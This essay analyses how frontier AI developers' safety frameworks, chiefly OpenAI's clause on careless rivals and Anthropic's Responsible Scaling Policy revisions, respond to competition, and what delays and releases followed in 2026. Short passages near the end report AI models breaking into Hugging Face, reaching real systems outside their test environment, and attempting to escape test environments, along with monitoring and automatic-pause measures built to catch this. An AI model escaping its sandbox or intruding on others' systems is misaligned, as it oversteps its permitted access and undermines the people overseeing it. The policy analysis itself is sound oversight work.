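As far as the public record shows, OpenAI has never invoked this clause. Any use should be easy to find, because the clause requires a public acknowledgement. OpenAI's main safety announcements of 2026 contain no such acknowledgement.

OpenAI's account of its cyber safeguards also suggests that it has not relaxed them. In February 2026 it deployed the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity, and it reports strengthening its protections with each launch since. *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, was the first to reach the Critical threshold. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT‑5.6 Sol. OpenAI justified Astra's release by the strength of its safeguards and did not cite a rival's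 conduct.

Other companies' models could still influence OpenAI's safeguards without the clause, because the Safety Advisory Group separately considers the baseline risk from those models. The group needs only to review their deployments and "any public evidence" of their safeguards, and OpenAI doesn't have to announce that the comparison affected the result. The group could therefore judge weaker safeguards sufficient without OpenAI ever using the clause. No evidence shows that this has happened, but OpenAI's silence about the clause doesn't rule it out.

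### What happens to the clause in the rewrite

The clause's future has been uncertain since August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described most of the document as dating from 2023, although the clause is newer. OpenAI promised an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework, but it published no new wording and did not mention the clause. Two weeks later, it judged Astra under the existing framework. In the 2025 text, OpenAI had instead expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

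In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's protections at each stage, from sandboxes during research to safeguards against misuse after release. Later that month, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards for developers. If rivals adopted such standards, OpenAI might no longer be the only one deciding what "comparable safeguards" means. The April 2025 wording still applies unless a revised framework removes or replaces the clause.

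Unlike the Preparedness Framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian and European law, has no clause that lets the company relax its requirements because of a rival. It doesn't replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) wrote "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks when it published the new document in May. Both documents apply to many of the same models.

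The legal document could make such a relaxation harder. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and to record why it considers the risk acceptable. It also covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If OpenAI decided that a rival's release justified weaker biological filters, the change might pass under the Preparedness Framework because it added little to the chance of thousands of deaths. But OpenAI would still need to justify the remaining risk of an attack that killed 60 people. This requirement is a real obstacle but not a fixed limit, because OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable, and its assessments may draw on "market analyses", which could include what rivals already sell.

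### Google DeepMind's appeal to wide adoption

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework makes a similar argument, but much less definitely. It says some mitigations are worth much less without wide adoption, which implies that the company might reasonably hold back a burdensome mitigation that others refuse to adopt. The statement doesn't specify how many developers would have to refuse, and it includes none of OpenAI's conditions.

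In the three-developer example, two companies protect their models well. One reader could call that wide adoption and conclude that A's safeguards are still worth having, while another could conclude that they are worth very little because an attacker needs only C's model. Google DeepMind's statement supports either conclusion, so an outsider would struggle to show that the company had misapplied it.

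The comparison with rivals more directly affects Google DeepMind's decision on whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. In the example, A could point to C's weak protection as a sign that its own release adds little risk, without having to show that it was still more protective than C. Google DeepMind makes this comparison only for misuse, but OpenAI's clause also covers self-improvement, where a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own model any safer.

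### How Meta's threshold loosens by itself

Meta's threshold, as METR quoted it in 2025, depends on what a model would "uniquely enable", so applying it means comparing the model with rivals' models before considering safeguards.

Suppose that in January only Meta has a model that can coach a novice through building a weapon. The model uniquely enables the attack, so it crosses the threshold. In March a rival releases a model that can do the same. In June Meta finishes another model with the same ability as its January one. On a plain reading, the new model does not uniquely enable the attack and falls below the threshold, even though it would help the novice just as much. The evaluators applied the same wording both times, and the result changed because of the rival's release. Meta never decided to relax the threshold, so it has no adjustment to announce.

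OpenAI would have to act differently on the same facts, because its High threshold for biology compares the model with the tools of 2021, and the June model would still cross it. To weaken the safeguards because of the March release, OpenAI would have to use its clause or argue that the safeguards were sufficient given the baseline risk. Either option would require someone to make a decision, even if the public didn't hear about it.

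Meta's test could also let a developer lower its safeguards further than OpenAI's clause does. In the three-developer example, OpenAI's clause kept A just above C's level of 2. If A's safeguards depended only on whether its model was unique, C's release could remove the need for them, and A could end up below C.

Even B's release might be enough to loosen A's rule, although B's filters block most attackers. B's model is as capable as A's, so if uniqueness depends on ability alone, A's model is no longer unique. If it depends on what attackers can actually obtain, A's model remains close to unique until C releases its own. The phrase "uniquely enable" fits the second reading better but doesn't exclude the first.

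A uniqueness test also gives developers a reason to let a rival reach a dangerous ability first, because the first company faces the full restrictions and later ones may face none. If a company moves ahead of its rivals, the threshold tightens again, but only for the new abilities. Once someone publishes the weights of a model with a given ability, no later model will be the only one to provide it.

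Meta's approach has a sensible rationale, since a developer can protect more people by concentrating on dangers that only its model creates. OpenAI credits Meta's framework as a partial source for its own criteria for which kinds of risk to track. One of those criteria is that a harm must be "net new", but OpenAI defines this as something people could not bring about with existing tools and "without access to frontier AI". Because the comparison excludes frontier AI, a harm can still count as new after a rival's model has made it possible.

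## Anthropic's commitments that depend on its lead

Anthropic had a relaxing clause before OpenAI did, and with fewer conditions. In February 2026 it replaced that clause with commitments that work in the opposite direction. It now starts from the protections it already has, and promises to delay in order to add stronger ones only when it is clearly ahead of its rivals or when all of them are careful. The change caused a dispute because many people believed Anthropic had promised to pause whatever its competitors did.

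### The promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) built the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Its models at the time, such as Claude 2, were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Each higher level required stronger security before training and stronger protection against misuse before release.

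Anthropic would test a model for the next level's warning signs every three months, and also whenever effective compute (computing power combined with better training methods) had grown fourfold. It set the tests to trigger somewhat below the level that worried it. If a model triggered them and the next level's security was not ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. It could resume only if the test turned out to be too cautious or once the security was in place. The company also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. It expected the ASL-3 requirements for security and for expert testing before release to be difficult to meet, and thought they might become relevant in the next year or two.

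Anthropic took almost no account of rivals in this scheme. It measured a model's danger against a baseline that excluded other advanced AI systems. A model could drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if defences improved or if dangerous information became easier to find, but not because another company's model had spread the information. The company explained in a footnote that other models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". If a rival had released an unfiltered model that helped novices make weapons, Anthropic would still have needed its own filters.

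Anthropic allowed one exception, for an "extreme emergency". If a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it, Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially. An ordinary commercial rival with poor safeguards would not have qualified. Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would make its case in public as far as possible.

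### The footnote about careless rivals

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis published by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says that Anthropic widened the exception in the second version of the policy. In version 2.1 (March 2025), the wording is in a footnote to the rule on how the company may amend its policy. The footnote covers the case where another frontier developer passes, or is about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangers the world. Anthropic wrote that "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case, because its own contribution to the risk would be small.

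If Anthropic lowered its safeguards because of a careless rival, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. It did not promise to remain safer than the rival, as OpenAI did in its clause a few weeks later. Anthropic could lower its safeguards based only on a forecast that the rival would soon pass the threshold.

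The rest of version 2.1 sounded much firmer. If Anthropic lacked the security a model required, it would pause the training of any model at least as capable and, in the worst case, delete the weights. Anthropic still measured help with weapons against a fixed baseline, the online resources of 2023, so rivals could affect only what it had to do after a model crossed the threshold. That possibility appeared only in the seventeenth footnote. Version 2.2, of May 2025, still opened by describing the policy as Anthropic's "public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

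Anthropic also softened the policy in these years for reasons unrelated to rivals. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that rushing the tests made them worse. In March 2025 it withdrew its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good, but the changes show that it usually dealt with an awkward requirement by amending it, and it never announced that it had used the footnote.

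### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 2.1 had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross it. But the company added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold.

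Crossing that threshold would not by itself have forced a pause, although the timing looks suspicious. The threshold required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that the company had reduced the risk from models with bad goals to acceptable levels. Anthropic was already publishing reports on a similar subject. The requirements were more demanding at a higher threshold, for models that dramatically accelerated AI progress. Those models would have needed at least ASL-4 security, able to protect the weights from theft by governments, and Anthropic had not yet specified what that involved.

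Version 3.0 moved this standard into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's own unconditional promises are more modest. It promises to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse, publish regular Risk Reports on its models, and carry out a list of safety projects. It expects to lead the industry in safety practices but does not guarantee the safety of AI that can automate research. Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite drew on more than two years' experience with the policy and was meant to make its decisions more transparent.

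Anthropic's main argument was that pausing is a collective action problem, because if a careful developer paused alone, careless ones would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME magazine that stopping model training would not have helped anyone, and that promises binding only Anthropic made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

This argument depends on the claim that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier than without it. If Anthropic's safety research needs the most advanced models, and if other developers copy its practices, losing its position would harm safety. But if its presence mainly makes rivals hurry, a pause could reduce the danger. Anthropic can't establish the claim by pointing to incentives that every developer faces, because a less careful company could use the same argument to justify staying at the frontier.

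The collective action problem also doesn't explain why Anthropic needed to rewrite the policy when it did. By Anthropic's own account, the situation it feared had not arisen, and the footnote in version 2.1 would have covered much of that situation. The rewrite changed the starting point. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to start with demanding safeguards that it could lower if rivals were careless, and now starts with weaker ones that it will raise if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead.

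| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.1 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| If required safeguards are not ready | Pause | Pause | Delay only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| If a rival is careless | No change, short of an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | No duty to delay unless Anthropic is clearly ahead |
| If every rival is careful | No change | No change | Match them or delay |
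| If the evidence about rivals is unclear | Safeguards stay | Safeguards stay | Anthropic uses its best judgment |

The last row probably matters most in practice, because companies know little about one another's unreleased models. Under the older versions, the strict requirement stayed in place when Anthropic lacked this knowledge. Under version 3.0, the duty to delay begins only once Anthropic has good evidence about its competitors, so it usually has no such duty when it knows little about them.

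Anthropic's recommendations also depend on competitors. It advises developers of the most advanced models to protect their weights against the strongest attackers not bound by a credible safety regime for the industry. Companies or states that join such a regime would no longer count as threats to one another's weights, so developers would need less security as more rivals joined. This gives developers a practical reason to want rivals included.

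### What Appendix A requires

Appendix A of the policy contains the commitments about rivals, each of which pairs a situation with a response. Their wording has not changed since February.

If Anthropic has built a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it commits to delaying development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

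Starting the delay requires clear evidence that no rival is close, but ending it requires only a change in Anthropic's belief. The policy doesn't define "soon" or "significant", so a company that expects a rival to catch up in five months could reasonably say either that its lead is significant or that the rival will catch up soon.

Delay also uses up the lead. Suppose Anthropic is eight months ahead, regards any lead under three months as insignificant, and stops while its rivals continue at full speed. After five months it is free to resume. That is long enough to finish safety work that takes four months, but if the work takes a year, Anthropic can go ahead with seven months of it unfinished. The strongest team in *Racing to the Precipice* behaves similarly, taking only as much care as its lead allows.

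Rivals can also influence how long the delay lasts. A rival can try to prolong it by hiding progress, or try to end it by announcing a breakthrough, real or not. Anthropic would have to judge the announcement without inside information, and it would have a commercial interest in believing it.

The matching commitment covers a different situation, in which competitors have highly capable models or soon will. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all of these competitors can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it must match or exceed their overall protection, and it will delay until it can. The commitment can therefore require stricter protection and cause real delays, but it does not apply if even one of these competitors cannot make that case.

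The condition becomes harder to meet as the number of rivals grows. Suppose each rival has an 80 percent chance of having strong safeguards, and Anthropic has a 70 percent chance of being able to confirm them if they exist. Each rival then passes with a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If the rivals are independent, the probability that all of them pass is about 31 percent for two rivals and about 10 percent for four. All four would have strong safeguards about 41 percent of the time, so Anthropic would be unable to confirm this in most of the cases where the commitment ought to apply. Anthropic hopes that developers will "invest in legible demonstrations" of their safety, which would raise the 70 percent. A rival has a mixed incentive to do so, because proving that it is careful obliges Anthropic to be as careful but also reveals how the rival's defences work.

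There is a gap between these two commitments. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model, two rivals are close behind, and one of them has weak safeguards. Neither duty to delay applies, because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and its competitors aren't all careful. People worry most about this kind of race, and Anthropic deliberately left it out of both commitments because it thinks pausing alone in that situation would do harm.

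Anthropic may still pause in the gap. In April 2026 it added a passage clarifying that Appendix A does not prevent it from holding models back in other circumstances, as it did with some models that year, and that it would "strongly consider" doing so. The passage does not set a standard that outsiders can hold Anthropic to.

The last commitment in the appendix, on adopting a rival's better safeguard, applies to any model. It requires strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than Anthropic's equivalent, and that Anthropic could introduce it at a similar or lower cost. The company will then make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay. Williams and Freund think this is valuable because it supports a "race to the top". It is probably the most useful of the three commitments now, since it doesn't depend on a future level of capability. But the cost condition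 excludes safeguards that work well because the rival was willing to pay more for them, which is the hardest case.

Appendix A does not require Anthropic to announce that one of these situations has begun or ended. Its Risk Reports explain why it has decided to proceed, but they appear only every three to six months, though Anthropic must publish an extra analysis within 30 days of determining that it is using a significantly riskier model internally. Anthropic has to compare its rivals' capabilities and safeguards only when it believes industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify proceeding. In that case it must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation, which is what remains of the 2025 footnote's promise to invest in lobbying for rules.

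### What counts as highly capable

The two commitments to delay cover only highly capable models, which Anthropic defines in terms of automating AI research. A model could help a well-funded team design a new pathogen and still fall outside both commitments. Anthropic's ordinary protections against weapons misuse would apply, but the company would not have promised to hold the model back while it led.

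Version 2.1 defined a dramatic acceleration as two years of growth in effective compute, at the average 2018–2024 rate, happening in a single year. Anthropic estimated that rate at about 35-fold a year by multiplying a 4.2-fold annual increase in computing power by 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements after training. Two years of such growth is a factor of about 1,000. Version 3.0 simplified the test to whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one.

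Readers pointed out that this was ambiguous, since a model might double researchers' productivity without doubling the pace of AI progress, which also depends on things such as computing power. In version 3.1, of April 2026, Anthropic specified that it meant the pace of progress. Under that version, the threshold is crossed if either Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or progress is, plausibly because of automation, twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI.

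Version 3.4, of July 2026, made the test based on pace harder to meet. Progress must now also be double the fastest rate that Anthropic has seen sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. The trend must also seem likely to lead to further acceleration, whereas the possibility was enough before.

An example with invented figures shows how much the wording matters. Let the average pace of 2018–2024 be 1, and suppose the fastest sustained pace without AI's help was 1.2. Suppose also that progress would now have slowed to 0.6 without AI's help, but AI is keeping it at 1.2. The table assumes that the other conditions hold.

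| Version | Pace needed | Actual pace | Threshold crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (February 2026) | 2.0 | 1.2 | No |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | 1.2 | 1.2 | Yes |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | 2.4 | 1.2 | No |

Anthropic made the July change with a case like this in mind. It argued that if AI was only offsetting a slowdown from other causes, progress might continue at the same speed, whereas the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. That reasoning is coherent, and nothing in the public record suggests that Anthropic made the change because of pressure from rivals. But in the example AI accounts for half of all progress, and the dangers of relying on AI researchers whose work people can't fully check don't depend on whether overall progress is speeding up. The policy covers those dangers under a separate heading, on misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, which includes no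 promise to delay.

The same definition determines when Anthropic must submit to outside review. A Risk Report needs an external reviewer if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that the public could not judge its conclusions. The July revision made the threshold harder to reach, so it postponed both a possible delay and a compulsory review. Since version 3.2, of late April, however, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review at any time, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers.

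Whichever wording applies, someone has to estimate how fast AI would progress without AI's help, which nobody can observe. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". As far as the public record shows, it has not declared any model highly capable, so neither commitment to delay has been tested. Version 3.4 is the latest revision in its changelog.

### How long leads last

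How often the lead commitment could apply depends on how long leads last. As an invented example, suppose the top position in a public ranking of AI models changes hands 17 times over a few years, with a median stay of seven weeks.

If a leader faces the same chance of being overtaken every week, a median of seven weeks means that about 28 percent of leads last three months and about 8 percent last six. Of 17 leads, roughly five would reach three months and one would reach six, and not all of them would be Anthropic's. The company would also have to recognise a long lead early. If gathering the evidence took a month, only three weeks of a typical lead would remain, too little time to build new protections against a government's spies.

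Even with real figures, a calculation like this would be only a rough guide to the commitment. A company keeps its lead when it replaces its own top-ranked model, so Anthropic's lead over other companies might last longer than any one of its models stays on top. A ranking of general ability would also be a poor measure of the automation of research, and it could not include unreleased models. A rival might seem to be months behind while it tests a better model in private. The real gap could therefore be larger or smaller than it appears, which is a problem for a rule that requires clear evidence.

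Leads may also grow once AI automates research. If a developer with a two-month lead doubled its own pace, it would make 24 months of ordinary progress in a year while its rival made 12, and its lead would grow to 14 months. The lead commitment might then apply in the situation Anthropic wrote it for. But the lead would grow only while Anthropic kept developing its models, and the commitment requires it to stop if it can't show that the risk is contained. Anthropic would have to either stop while its lead was still short and doubtful, or accept the risk and continue until the lead was clear.

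If leads are usually as short as the seven weeks in this example, "clear evidence" of a significant lead would be rare, because so short a lead would hardly support a claim that no competitor will soon have a similar model. Anthropic could meet the condition if it had made an unusual breakthrough and knew a good deal about its rivals' unreleased work, but public rankings would not be enough to establish such a lead.

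### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics accused Anthropic of abandoning a binding promise to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended the change in a blog post. According to Williams and Freund, he acknowledged that the biggest change was the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause as needed to keep risks low. Others replied that the commitments had been stronger than "implied."

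The texts support both sides, depending on the year. In 2023 Anthropic wrote "We commit to pause training" in the main body of the policy and explicitly refused to treat rivals' models as an excuse, so calling the commitment "implied" understates it. From the second version on, the footnote made the promise conditional, so by 2026 the company was giving up a much weaker commitment than its critics supposed. If Anthropic broke its original promise, it did so mostly when it widened the exception, well before February 2026. Williams and Freund add that the company left people with the impression that the pause was binding and failed to correct it.

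There is also no public evidence that Anthropic was violating the old policy when it replaced it. It kept its existing safeguards, and Version 1.0 had reserved the board's power to amend the policy, though it led readers to expect that most changes would be incremental. It is more accurate to say that Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before it had to act on it than to say that it broke the promise. The difference may be small for anyone who had relied on the promise, since a commitment to pause is useful only if it still holds when pausing would require a sacrifice.

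Karnofsky's defence, as Williams and Freund summarise it, is partly practical. Developing the ASL-3 protections took a lot of work, and he argued that nobody can currently achieve the highest grade of security, which is meant to withstand the most capable governments. He also thought sufficient regulation looked unlikely. A company committed to an impossible standard would have to stop indefinitely or find a way around its own rule.

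Anthropic's other justification is that the new policy lets it describe risks more candidly. Under the old one, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to admit it. Williams and Freund find this persuasive. They compare three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the footnote to escape, or drop it openly and offer more transparency in exchange. They prefer the third, partly because the footnote would have tempted the company to claim that its marginal risk was small when it was not.

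The new policy does not fully remove these incentives. Anthropic must be ready to delay if it declares a model highly capable and finds clear evidence that it has a lead, so it still has a reason to avoid either conclusion. It can also still argue that its marginal risk is small, although its board and the Trust must now approve any report that relies heavily on that argument. This is a better check than the footnote had, but both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance.

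Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the change and became more positive as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they saw the change as a smaller loss than others did. They approve of the Risk Reports, especially because these cover models that the company uses only internally, and of the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that are not firm commitments. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of those goals by launching ambitious security projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Both are real progress, but starting the projects is much easier than achieving the security they are meant to produce.

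Their criticisms mostly concern what the pause would have done for everyone else. They argue that if a leading company stopped because it considered its own model too dangerous, the signal would be believable because it was costly, and it might push governments to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies releasing the model anyway would not have the same effect. They also fear that other developers will cite Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own policies without adding any transparency. Finally, they argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it has.

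They suggest that Anthropic could have promised more regardless of what its rivals did, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability. These commitments would burden the company far less than a pause, and outsiders could check them more easily than a claim about who is ahead. The policy provides for a yearly third-party review, but only of whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. A judgment that the company had no significant lead, and so had no duty to delay, could pass that review without anyone outside the company checking whether it was right.

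## How developers behaved under competitive pressure in 2026

OpenAI has never announced using its clause on careless rivals, and Anthropic has never declared a model highly capable, so neither company's rules about competitors have been publicly tested. Both companies nevertheless gave up time or sales for safety in 2026, sometimes while rivals were releasing new models.

| Decision | Date | Length | Stated reason |
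|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps its Mythos-class models off general sale | February to June | About four months | Safeguards against cyberattack were not ready |
| OpenAI pauses part of its training | Reported in August | Two weeks | Its models had broken into Hugging Face |
| Anthropic delays training its next model | November to January | At least six weeks | To protect the model's weights and improve its alignment |
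| Anthropic keeps each new frontier model out of research on more capable ones | Announced 30 November | 14 days per model | To give people time to study the model first |
| Anthropic stops general release of new frontier models | Announced 30 November | Open-ended | To get better at detecting misuse |

OpenAI also paused training in September and shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Anthropic holds back Mythos

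Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February but did not put them on general sale until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a post on X by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

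In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. Anthropic therefore led Chinese developers in this skill by roughly eight months at most, and it kept the models off general sale for about half of that time. American rivals may have caught up sooner.

A company gives up less by withholding a model from sale than by not having it, because it can still use the model in its own research and share it with partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos from the start. The hold was also imperfect. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post very critical of Anthropic, reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day the company announced it in April.

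No rule about rivals required Anthropic to hold back Mythos. Its promise to delay while it leads covers only models that could automate AI research, and its unconditional promises on misuse concern chemical and biological weapons. The passage in its policy about holding models back in other circumstances dates from April, two months after the hold began, so Anthropic seems to have used its discretion. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's examples of restraint were expensive but thinks that other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic to act as it did in several of them. If Mythos was one of those cases, the hold is weaker evidence of what the company would do with a free choice.

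### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI introduced costly new monitoring with its August pause, after its models broke into Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), the new tools should alert OpenAI's safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model. If the teams can't resolve the alert in that time, the tools trigger an automatic pause.

The automatic pause has a fixed trigger that does not depend on competitors. It may hold up better under pressure than a general promise to be careful, because nobody has to argue for stopping as a deadline approaches. However, it covers only activity that the monitoring detects, and OpenAI can change the settings.

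A pause after a public break-in is also weaker evidence of restraint than one without an incident. OpenAI would have risked trouble with customers and regulators if it had carried on, so even a company that cared only about its business might have paused.

OpenAI's clause on rivals only permits weaker safeguards, so it could not have caused any of the company's pauses or the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. Neither could the Safety Advisory Group's separate review of other companies' deployments. If these parts of the framework had any effect, they made it easier to continue.

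OpenAI also delayed its public listing. It had filed confidentially in June, but in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out going public in 2026, citing concerns about AI safety. Saini and Wang report in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that volatile markets were leading other companies to delay their listings too, so safety may not have been the only reason. The decision postponed raising money from public investors but did not by itself slow the development of any model.

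### Anthropic delays its next model

In a prospectus for its share offering, filed on 26 October, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining, the first stage of building a model, for more than a month on a new model. It said it did this to strengthen protection against theft of the model's weights. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) called the delay a pause, but Anthropic had postponed the start of a training run, not interrupted one.

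On 30 November, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, and added better alignment as a second reason. Tech Trenches treats the two disclosures as the same delay, which fits the dates. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

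Anthropic has used the time to improve its security. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, mostly from teams that train and run models, and it is now moving more than 100 others. These employees could otherwise have been building the next model.

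Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because the race is close. By his account, only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is almost half the gap between the American companies. It is 12 to 23 percent of a six-to-12-month lead over Chinese models. These figures assume that the delay stops all of Anthropic's work, but the company can keep improving and selling models it has already pretrained.

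A week's delay may also mean losing more progress than it used to. WPXI reports that METR, after reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a six-week delay would lose about as much progress on such tasks as a 12-week delay would have a year earlier.

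Anthropic's written commitment to delay while it leads doesn't explain this decision either. The company has not declared any model highly capable, and Amodei's statement about how close American developers are would make it hard to claim "clear evidence" of a safe lead. By Mathur's account, Anthropic raised its standard for starting training, then delayed because it had not met the new standard. A requirement did hold up the work, but Anthropic chose the requirement, when to introduce it and how to test whether it was met.

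Even so, competition may have affected what Anthropic felt able to do. Both of its long delays came when it had some reason to think it was ahead. Amodei says that Anthropic had a lead of several months when it held back Mythos. In late October, shortly after the prospectus appeared, Mowshowitz judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic again had clearly the best model on the market. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also argues that the American lead over China leaves room for reasonable precautions. Anthropic might therefore behave roughly as its lead commitment describes without ever invoking it. Two delays at one company are too few to establish that. By November, Google was also claiming first place on one ranking of coding tools.

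### The 14-day wait

Anthropic's models already do much of the work of building their successors. The company now keeps any newly trained model that "advances the frontier" out of research on more capable models for 14 days, but exempts work on safety, alignment and security. The wait gives people time to study a model before it helps to build the next one. Amodei wants a law requiring a much longer wait.

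How much research progress Anthropic loses by waiting 14 days depends on how much better the new model is. If the new model would make research 10 percent faster than its predecessor does, researchers using the old model do 14 days' work when they could have done the equivalent of 15.4, so they lose about a day and a half of progress. If it would make research 50 percent faster, they lose seven days. Anthropic therefore loses the most when the improvement is large, which is also when people have the most reason to study the model first.

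This is the only decision here that might depend on competitors. Suppose Google releases a model better than any of Anthropic's, and Anthropic then trains one that equals it. If "the frontier" means the best models in the industry, Anthropic's new model does not advance it, and Anthropic could use the model for research immediately. If it means Anthropic's own best model, the wait applies. Under the first reading, the rule would have the same weakness as Meta's uniqueness test, which is that it would bind a developer less once that developer had fallen behind.

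The exemption leaves room for judgment too. A better tool for finding errors in a model's reasoning could make the model both safer and more capable, so under the rule somebody at Anthropic has to decide which kind of work that is. Amodei calls the wait an experiment, which suggests the company doesn't yet consider it a lasting commitment.

### What the companies kept releasing

Anthropic kept releasing new models despite the delays and the calls for a slower pace. On 12 September, Amodei first asked the industry to slow down. Ten days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which Saini and Wang describe as an effort to keep pace with OpenAI after the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and its shares began trading ten days later.

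The releases do not contradict the September essay outright, because Amodei had mainly asked governments and companies to slow down together and had not promised that Anthropic would unilaterally stop releasing models. But Anthropic found it could afford to delay a training run whose product it could not have sold for months, while it still released models that could earn money within days.

OpenAI also kept developing models. It had released Astra after strengthening its safeguards, and in late October Mowshowitz already expected a 6.2 version. If he was right, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra did not end the series.

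Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post hostile to Amodei's proposals. At that rate, Google would release about five more during a six-week delay at Anthropic, although models in the same family may share much of their training. Google says the last of the four, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build better AI.

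Google's releases fit the argument that a developer that slows down alone loses ground, but they are weak evidence for it. Google had probably planned the releases long before Anthropic announced a delay in November, since a company would need more than a few days to respond to such an announcement.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that restraint spreads more slowly and by a different route. He writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that after a few such conversations other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much it matters to recruits.

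The monitoring tools could be an example of safeguards spreading. Fortune reports that Anthropic built a system similar to OpenAI's, which blocks attempts by a model to escape its test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic's commitment on matching a rival's better safeguards might have applied. But Anthropic had reason to want better monitoring even if OpenAI had built none. Hindustan Times reports that four Anthropic models had reached real computer systems outside the test environment during safety tests because a testing partner had left internet access on.

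### What Anthropic told investors

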